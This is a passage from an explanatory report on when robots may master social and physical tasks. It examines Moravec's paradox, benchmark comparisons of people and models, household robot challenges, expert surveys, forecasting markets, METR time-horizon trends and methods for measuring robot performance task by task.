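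The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Minsky is right, the obstacle is that people can't explain the skill, and a machine that learns from examples doesn't need an explanation. If Moravec is right, the skill itself is complex and will be hard to reproduce by any method.

Social skill seems to fit both. Animals were reading one another's movements long before humans could speak, and a person who notices that a friend is upset often can't say how they knew. Writing a letter of condolence takes people much more effort than noticing, and language models do it well. But Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and models have since passed a Turing test.

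### Epoch AI's ranking of tasks

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) tried to turn the idea into a ranking of tasks. Erdil starts by arguing that evolution must have had more influence on how the brain learns than on what it knows, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, far too few to store a setting for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

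Erdil then compares brains with AI systems. A brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ in its first billion seconds (about thirty years). Leading AI systems already used at least as much computation and far more data, yet people were still better at many things. So the brain must have better learning methods for some skills. Erdil expects these to be old skills that mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, mainly perception and movement.

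Erdil thinks these skills look easy because people hardly differ in them. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, and almost everyone can pick up a cup. This suggests a forecasting rule that machines should take over a task sooner when the gap between typical and outstanding performers with the same training is wider.

By this rule, machines should take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should keep their work longer. Erdil called this picture speculative and noted that Moravec's original version has a problem, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

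The ranking has held up well for two years, with software and mathematics advancing much faster than plumbing. But Erdil also took the supply of training data into account, and code is plentiful and easy to test, so the success doesn't show that evolution explains the difference. Senior management would be a better test. The wide gap between good and bad managers suggests the job should be easier for machines, while the lack of training data suggests it should be harder.

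The ranking gives little direct information about social skill. Erdil gives teachers as an example of people who work in person without needing complex perception. That is doubtful, because a good teacher sees from a child's face that an explanation hasn't worked. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies similar ideas to the US labour market, adds a measure of tacit knowledge, or what people know but can't put into words. Noticing a child's confusion would probably score high on it.

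### Narayanan's critique

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay attention to only two of the four possible kinds of task. The table uses his examples.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
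|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, identifying hit songs |

Every day, programmers solve tasks like measuring brightness without publishing papers about them. Few serious researchers work on predicting share prices, because they expect to fail. Researchers focus instead on tasks like football, which is a good test of progress, and web search, which is useful.

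Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four boxes, so that ease for people doesn't predict ease for machines and the correlation is zero. If researchers discuss all the football-like and search-like tasks but only ten from each of the other two boxes, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.8, and the paradox would look like a general law.

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary story weak. Moravec admired reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed in closed worlds with fixed rules but fail in open-ended situations that require common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on everything animal brains learned earlier, rather than being a separate skill.

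Narayanan's main counterexample is machine vision. People cited it as proof of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but took decades to start running neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, so relying on the paradox to rule one out is false comfort. He would rather societies adapt to technologies that already exist, because even breakthroughs take years to spread.

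His point about selection is the strongest, because it holds no matter how good the evolutionary explanation is. His suspicion about reasoning looks less plausible now. Today's models miscount coffee mugs yet help with famous problems in mathematics, which should not be possible if abstract reasoning depended on the perceptual skills of animals.

### Testing the reversal

Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions that the best models usually but not consistently got right, partly tests the paradox. Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The models scored 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

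This is the pattern Moravec described, but the way the questions were chosen could have produced much of it. At least one of five models had to get each question wrong during writing. Models rarely fail at simple arithmetic or logic, so the writers may have needed fiddlier questions there, and people make mistakes on fiddly questions too. One question asked for all the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four people who tried it added or left out a letter. People also had to work without calculators or any way to copy text.

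Other studies found that people and machines tend to struggle with the same things. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Within each kind, puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The correlations between one model and another were about as strong.

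*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks and measured difficulty for people by how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, compared with 44% of those that take under half an hour. The exceptions to this pattern were mostly short tasks that depend on looking and reacting. A person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably.

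So difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines fairly well when comparing two Sudokus, but poorly when comparing a Sudoku with a moving window. Much of social interaction resembles the moving window, so how easy people find it is a poor basis for forecasting sociable robots.

Even among nearly identical questions, ease for people doesn't predict which ones a model will fail. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with one of the exam's four-question families, it usually struggled with just one variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. An engineer who checks that a robot can tell which of two cups is nearer may therefore learn little about how it will do when someone moves the cups.

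Mistakes in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to correct them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of mathematical families in which it got every attempt right rose from 55% to 98%. For visual families, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. Hidden and overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

But newer models are much better at the visual questions. On the same measure, scores rose from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster who assumed that models would always be weak at these questions would have been wrong within one generation of models.

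### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan also made a forecast-like claim. He wrote that reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth.

AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published in August 2026, Schneier (2026) still judged models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. An AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future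 of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) complains that a major result interrupted every attempt to write about the subject.

These results make Narayanan's claim look too strong for mathematics. The models did not have a short list of legal moves, as in chess, and experts had failed to solve the problems for generations. But proving a stated conjecture is only part of research. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying "We still haven't solved math", because the company's model was not building new branches of the subject. In a conversation between Epoch AI and Litt, the interviewer pointed out that abilities are also uneven within mathematics. A contrast between thinking and perceiving can't explain that unevenness.

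Narayanan's essay offers a better guide to what machines find difficult than its own conclusion. He suggests that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check quickly whether an answer is right. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones work. A model can't learn this way to argue a legal case or comfort someone, because a computer can't quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. The mathematical results therefore fit his explanation, even though they undermine his conclusion.

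### Household tasks that fell quickly

Robots have also beaten expectations at physical tasks, including 15 household challenges that Benjie Holson set in September 2025. He divided them into five groups, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The robot had to work by itself, in an uncut video, and take no more than ten times as long as he did. Holson explained in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that he chose tasks beyond the methods of the time. Robots learned by copying people who steered them, and the robots usually had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of one to three centimetres.

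By late December the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. They had no force sensors, so they judged how hard they were pressing from camera images, for example by watching the knife squash the bread. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

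By his own account, he thought robots would manage some bronze tasks within a month or two, most of the others within the next six months, and the hardest in a year to a year and a half, although the magazine says he expected the challenges to take years. His original post put only one task 3 to 10 years away, which was hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence did not attempt it because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

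In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The total of 11 appears to include peeling an orange, which they did with a tool, against the rules. A robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era later peeled one by hand, according to the trade site GMT8 Press. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations. A comparison model without Physical Intelligence's general robot training failed at all of them, so the short training time depended on a great deal of earlier data.

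Holson shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He did not shorten it further because the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times more data. Figure later tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, and the results suggest progress on this problem too, though the robots failed in 44% of trials.

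Running has improved even faster. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's record. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of the robots in the sprints then crashed into the padded wall at the end. Mobility was one of the two skills Moravec thought nearly impossible for machines, so his examples are out of date. But his paradox describes the race quite well, because people find it very hard to run that fast and easy to stop afterwards.

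The roboticist Jonathan Roberts thinks the practical events are a better test than the sports. He thinks the hardest part for a robot is recognising that something has not gone to plan and working out what to do next. Social repair also requires a robot to do both.

### Charades

Mitchell's 2021 paper used charades as an example of a game that is easy for people but was far beyond any AI of the time. The example came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that the game takes acting, language and theory of mind. Charades is a useful test for a social robot because the players have to communicate without words.

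Later tests cover only the guessing half of the game. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, showed people and models animated figures miming 86 actions, such as shooting a basketball. With four answers to choose from, people were almost always right, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right 52% of the time. Without a list of answers, the model scored 20%, but a suitable background, such as a basketball court, raised this to 51%, so it was relying heavily on the scenery. When it failed, it had usually misperceived the movement rather than misinterpreted a movement it saw correctly.

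Longer performances were also difficult for machines. In Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' *MIMEQA*, people correctly answered 86% of questions about mime videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 38%, and 16% without the videos.

The gap is narrower in a newer test of non-verbal social reasoning in early childhood, *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), where GPT-5 mini scored 73% and people scored 88%. The model was better than people at naming the main activity in a video (80% against 68%). It was much worse at judging whether people were attending to the same thing (61% against 93%) and at saying what an action led to (60% against 94%). A robot with similar scores might recognize that a family was playing a board game but fail to detect that the grandmother had stopped following it.

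Silence seems to be especially difficult for language models. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) found that most models came close to people's performance in working out what a spoken reply implied. When the reply was silence, they interpreted it correctly 45% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Giving the models a few worked examples improved their understanding of non-verbal replies.

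Mitchell's example has therefore held up better than her remark about conversation. But these tests used small or older models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that a current model would do better at guessing mimes. The tests also leave out the acting. In a real game, the person miming sees the guessers get it wrong and tries a different gesture, which requires perception, theory of mind and a body at the same time.

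### Data and feedback as a better guide

Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data. People don't post instructions for how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because they already know how and can't put it into words. A model trained on the web therefore learns little about the skill until someone records the movements. This adds a remedy to Minsky's explanation and predicts that an "easy" skill will stop being hard for machines once there are enough good examples.

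The supply of data and feedback accounts for several cases better than human effort does.

| Skill | Effort for people | Data and feedback for machines | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Very high | A computer can check every attempt | AI has helped solve some of the most famous problems |
| Naming objects in photographs | Almost none | Huge collections of labelled pictures | Rapid progress from about 2012 |
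| Using a key | Little | Hours of demonstrations, on top of general robot training | Done within months, but not consistently |
| Timing a reply | Almost none | Much recorded speech, but few recordings that separate the speakers | Close to human speed, with more mistakes |
| Steadying someone who sways | Little for a skilled carer | Few recordings, and practice could injure people | No reliable demonstration |

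Four of the five skills take people little effort, yet machines' results on those four range from rapid success to none. Five hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, and Narayanan's objection about selection applies to this table too. Besides data, hardware also constrains robots. More demonstrations would not have made Physical Intelligence's gripper fit inside a sleeve, and they won't make a light robot heavy enough to lean on.

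Robots may learn some social skills sooner than others. Companies can record millions of spoken conversations, so robots' conversational timing may improve quickly, even though timing is an old skill that people use unconsciously and without effort. Learning to judge whether a silence means agreement, hurt or tiredness could take longer, because the person who fell silent may never tell the robot which it was.

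## How reliable are expert forecasts and trend lines?

The supply of data and feedback gives some idea of which skills robots will learn first, but not when they will learn them. To estimate a date, forecasters usually ask experts, look at how long similar technologies took, or extend a trend line. Each method can produce dates decades apart, depending on the wording of a question or the choice of starting point.

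### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from a group led by Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The group had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

Each respondent gave forecasts for four of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. For each task, respondents gave three points on a probability curve, such as the number of years until the chance of feasibility would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The survey's forecast is the date when the average curve reaches 50%.

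None of the tasks resembled the scene in the bedroom. The closest physical tasks were folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. The closest social task was telephone banking, which a machine had to do as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". Respondents gave each of these tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

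The laundry forecast may already have come true, but it is hard to tell. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, describe a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% judged acceptable. But DYNA's robots handled simple, uniform items, and worked at about 60% of human speed on napkins. The survey counts the forecast as met if a top laboratory *could* build, within a year, a system that handles ordinary laundry at human speed, and outsiders can't observe whether a laboratory could do that.

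The surveyed researchers were clearly wrong about the order in which machines would master some tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, list the tasks respondents expected to take longest. Respondents expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, or by about 2040, and a machine to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by about 2050. AI helped solve two Millennium Prize problems in 2026, about 24 years early, though these may not strictly count because the survey required a solution without further human input. Meanwhile, Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that no robot had even attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC.

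Researchers have also been too optimistic. Respondents in the later surveys predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. They also predicted a later date for the job of retail salesperson, the occupation in the survey that depends most on face-to-face contact.

### How wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and they asked the same about every *occupation*. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

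Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They suggest that respondents may think of physical work when reading "occupations" but not when reading "tasks". If so, the later date is more relevant to robots. But the occupation question also followed questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked.

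Forecasts also vary with the form of the answer and where the respondent studied. Respondents who gave the year when the chance would reach 50% put machines that can do every task 17 years away. Those who gave the chance for particular years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, put them 34 years away. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others did.

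Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", not when they would be feasible. For a home robot, the two dates could be years apart, and neither is the date a family could buy one.

### Do experts always say 20 years?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. In more than a third, the forecast date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

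Their result is a reason to be wary of forecasts of "about 20 years", which may mean little more than "not soon, but in my career". It doesn't show that such a forecast is wrong today. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure is in the suspicious range, but the wait has been shrinking, and it would stay the same if the forecasts were empty.

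### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see how their views change. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions. In the panel's first report (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and this happened the year after the report.

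The experts have also underestimated progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. A METR researcher made forecasts in January 2026 and found a month later that the ones for software engineering were much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

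Not every forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who entered a contest to make predictions about AI in 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated companies' revenue.

Robot forecasts and software forecasts should be corrected by different amounts. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it arrives this century. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a system that outperforms most professionals at *non-physical* work, so a system could meet the definition without being able to pick up a pair of glasses.

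### Forecasting sites and markets

Some public forecasts are specifically about robots. Metaculus (2024) is a site that combines many people's estimates, and people bet play money on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*

| Question | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? (Metaculus) | 45%, later 74% | October 2025, July 2026 |
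| Will there be a reliable, general household robot before 2030? (Manifold) | 67%, later 49% | January 2025, December 2025 |
| When will there be a reliable, general household robot? (Metaculus) | August 2032 | October 2025 |
| When will robots on sale be able to build a PC? (Metaculus) | August 2030 | 2026 |
| When will a robot be able to change a nappy? (Metaculus) | July 2041 | October 2025 |

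Forecasters became more confident about a cheap robot and less confident about a reliable one. These views are compatible, because a robot can be cheap without doing its chores well, and NEO already costs about $20,000. The forecast dates overlap only slightly, so news may also explain part of the difference.

The nappy question is the closest to physical care. Forecasters expect robots to reach this milestone about nine years after a reliable household robot arrives, so they apparently think handling a small, wriggling person is much harder than tidying up. This fits the view that physical support requires a separate advance.

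These numbers deserve only moderate trust. The estimate for a household robot came from 53 people and ranged from April 2029 to June 2038, and the estimate for building a PC came from 19 people. People who forecast robots for fun may also be more enthusiastic about them than average, and none of the questions covers whether a robot could comfort someone.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Suppose home robots in 2026 are at the same stage as an earlier technology at its first milestone, and will take as long from there. The table shows the resulting dates for three technologies, with two possible starting points for each.

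| Technology | Outcome | From an early start | From a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Driverless taxis in parts of five US cities, 2025 | A talk on a self-driving car, 1987: 38 years, so 2064 | Cars drive themselves across a desert, 2005: 20 years, so 2046 |
| Speech recognition | Software matches professional transcribers on recorded phone calls, 2016 | A machine recognises spoken digits, 1952: 64 years, so 2090 | Dictation software for home computers, 1997: 19 years, so 2045 |
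| Written conversation | GPT-4.5 passes a Turing test, 2025 | ELIZA, 1966: 59 years, so 2085 | GPT-3, 2020: 5 years, so 2031 |

The forecasts range from 2031 to 2090. The predicted date often depends more on the forecast's starting point than on the technology, and dates for written conversation alone differ by 54 years. The predicted outcomes aren't equivalent either. Two years after software matched human transcribers on phone calls, the robot Pepper could not understand customers in a noisy supermarket.

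Self-driving cars are probably the best comparison for the physical side of social robotics, because they work among strangers and their mistakes can injure people. But Rivière and Denain argue that navigation is more forgiving than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* adds that homes vary far more than highways. Both points suggest that robots will take longer than cars. However, a robot has the advantage that it can move slowly around a home, which is often impossible for a car in traffic.

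Language models may be a better match for how robots now learn. Rivière and Denain see early signs that training a general model first, then adapting it to each task, works better than starting from scratch. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which the general model matched or beat specialised ones on nearly all tasks, based on 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Language models improved very quickly after a similar change.

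But the fast date of 2031 leaves out manufacturing. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies can copy software but have to build each robot. A reasonable forecaster might base one date on language models, for the robot's conversation, and another on self-driving cars, for its behaviour in a room, then take the later date.

### How METR measures a trend

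METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long skilled people need for each. They then have a model attempt the tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

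Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. The researchers plot *h* for leading models against their release dates and work out how long *h* takes to double.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described a similar rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

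If the trend continues, models will reach a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. That is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours and would take about 22 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated earlier, they would reach it in mid-2030.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it changed the set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89 for the same models, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact speed.

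Progress also looks weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that in earlier research, agents' performance dropped substantially when graders looked at the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

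### Why a software trend doesn't give a date for robots

The time a task takes a person is a reasonable measure of difficulty for software but a poor one for live interaction. Steadying a woman who sways takes about two seconds, and noticing that she is upset takes even less. On METR's scale, both would be among the easiest tasks, and models would have passed them years ago.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for a robot that someone depends on. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones, but the curve allows a rough estimate. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or about 5.4 hours. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to double about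 as often, though they would start much lower.

A robot also can't retry a remark the way a software agent reruns a program, because the other person has already heard it.

There is no established trend line of this kind for robots that deal with people, because robot makers choose their own tasks and often change them from one model to the next. But some of their results could be the start of one. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. That is about five failures, or one every five hours. If DYNA or someone else repeated the same test every few months, forecasters could see how fast the failure rate was improving. That trend would still cover only napkin folding, not tasks that involve handling people, such as changing a baby's nappy.

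### Could AI speed up robotics?

The software trend could still bring robots closer indirectly if AI speeds up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

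How much this would help robotics depends on the share of the work that AI can accelerate. If that share is *s*, and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the original time. Suppose a project would otherwise take ten years:

| Share of work AI can speed up | That work goes twice as fast | That work goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.5 years | 5.5 years |
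| Nine-tenths | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |

If half the work consists of building hardware, testing it and running trials with people, even an infinitely fast AI researcher can't bring the total below five years.

For some skills, the share is clearly large. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids learn to walk in simulation before transferring the skill to a real body. Better AI can improve both the simulator and the training, but Biswas also credits much better hardware for the recent progress. The share is probably smaller for supporting a frail person, because engineers would need careful trials with real people, which can't be rushed.

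### What roboticists and company leaders expect

Robotics experts disagree at least as much as AI researchers do. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told journalists that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", not a five-year one. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American quotes both. Each forecast suits its author's business, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's warehouse carts compete with humanoids.

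A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interests is more informative. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree, the Chinese company that made Genatowski's robot, Tova. In August 2026 he said that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development is slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). Wang sells humanoids, so he had a reason to sound more confident. But Unitree had just made a very successful stock-market debut in Shanghai, so he may also have wanted to calm investors' expectations.

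Biswas is close to the research and has less commercial interest in promoting robots. In the AIhub discussion, published on 4 November 2026, he described a sudden improvement at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, where humanoids now fall less often and no longer need people to follow them around. This year 55 humanoid teams took part, and the competition's trustees, who play against the robots every year, found it "less easy" than before. But he said that having humanoids take over work in places built for people presupposes functioning humanoids, and that "as of today, that is absolutely not the case".

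Biswas's two statements are compatible. A robot that has just learned to stay on its feet during a football match has improved enormously but may still be a poor choice for almost any job. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol who took part in the same discussion, expects that several specialised robots working together might match a person's abilities better than one humanoid. That could work for housework, but less well for the woman in the bedroom, who needs one robot for both conversation and support.

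Banks forecast sales of humanoid robots rather than their abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, while acknowledging technical, regulatory and economic hurdles. JPMorgan expects US production to reach 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026). Banks advise investors and companies in the industry, so they benefit from interest in it.

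JPMorgan's forecast is still far more cautious than the one Brooks cites, that about 13 million US homes will have humanoids by 2030. At 400,000 a year, US factories would need more than 32 years to make that many humanoids, though imports from China could shorten that time.

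## How can the remaining distance be measured piece by piece?

Another way to estimate the distance is to measure how far a robot falls short of a person at each part of a job. This shows where robots have nearly caught up with people and where they have hardly begun, though it doesn't produce a date by itself. Anyone can repeat the measurements a year later.

### Defining the task and splitting it up

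The task needs a definition clear enough for two observers to agree whether the robot succeeded. In *Teleopit* (2026), a humanoid must put a bottle in a box, and a trial succeeds if the bottle is still in the box at the end and no operator has intervened. "Comforts the woman after her phone call" is much harder to score. A researcher could use narrower criteria, such as whether the robot lets her finish speaking and stops when she wants to be left alone. Several people should judge each recording separately, since they will sometimes disagree, and the woman should give her own rating.

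The next stage is to split the task into parts. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) divides drilling a hole into five steps. In one version, a person still does three of them: selecting the spot, bringing the drill roughly into position and withdrawing it afterwards. The robot does the fine alignment and the drilling. For fastening a screw, the person still does four of seven steps. These counts show how many steps are left to automate, but not how hard each one is.

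Testing only the whole task can leave most of its parts unmeasured. Sharrock and colleagues originally designed Butter-Bench as one long errand, but the models kept getting stuck on the navigation, so nobody could see how they would handle the later stages. The researchers then added separate tests of the parts, but kept the full errand because parts that work separately can still fail together.

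### Comparing robots and people on equal terms

A person working by hand has both a better body and a better brain than any robot. To separate the effects of the two, researchers can compare performance on the same task when a person does it by hand, when a person controls the robot, and when software controls the robot. The difference between the first two comes from the robot's body and controls, while the difference between the last two comes mainly from the software.

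*Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) measured the first difference with a Unitree G1, the same model as Genatowski's Tova. *Teleopit* measured the second difference for its bottle task, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *RoboDojo*, a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks for two-armed robots.

| Task | Person by hand | Person controlling the robot | Software controlling the robot |
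|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a tool to a bin about 4 metres away | 4 seconds | 72 seconds, 100% success | – |
| Painting a sheet of paper | 47 seconds | 149 seconds, 80% success | – |
| Putting a bottle in a box | – | 96 of 100 | 18 of 20 and 19 of 20 |
| RoboDojo's 18 tasks | – | 100% | 12.8% for the best model |

Better software alone would not make the humanoid as quick as a builder, because even a person working through the robot's body and controls took 18 times as long to carry the tool. But in RoboDojo, the robots' arms and grippers were good enough for every task, so software caused most of the failures.

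A success rate means little without a description of the task. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 was evaluated on both of the last two tests. It put the bottle in the box 19 times out of 20, but succeeded in only 3 of 180 RoboDojo trials, well below the best model. The bottle test used the same set-up as the 96 demonstrations the model was trained on. RoboDojo's tasks include plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack.

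Human baselines can be biased in either direction. RoboDojo's operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so their results show what the robot's body can do, not how an average person would manage. Butter-Bench's interface suited language models better than people, and the models finished faster when they succeeded. A fair test gives people time to practise and lets them see only what the robot's cameras see.

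### New places and repeated trials

A robot may do well only in the room where it learned. RoboDojo's simulated tests measure this by changing the background, lighting and objects, and adding up to 25 pieces of clutter. The model that scored highest in the standard scenes fell from 22.0 points out of 100 to 1.6, and the runner-up fell from 21.3 to 7.0.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. A tester with limited time should therefore vary the viewpoint and starting positions first.

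Tests of a social robot also have to vary the people who interact with it. The testers should include someone who speaks softly, someone who uses a walking frame and someone who dislikes robots, and none of them should have helped build the robot.

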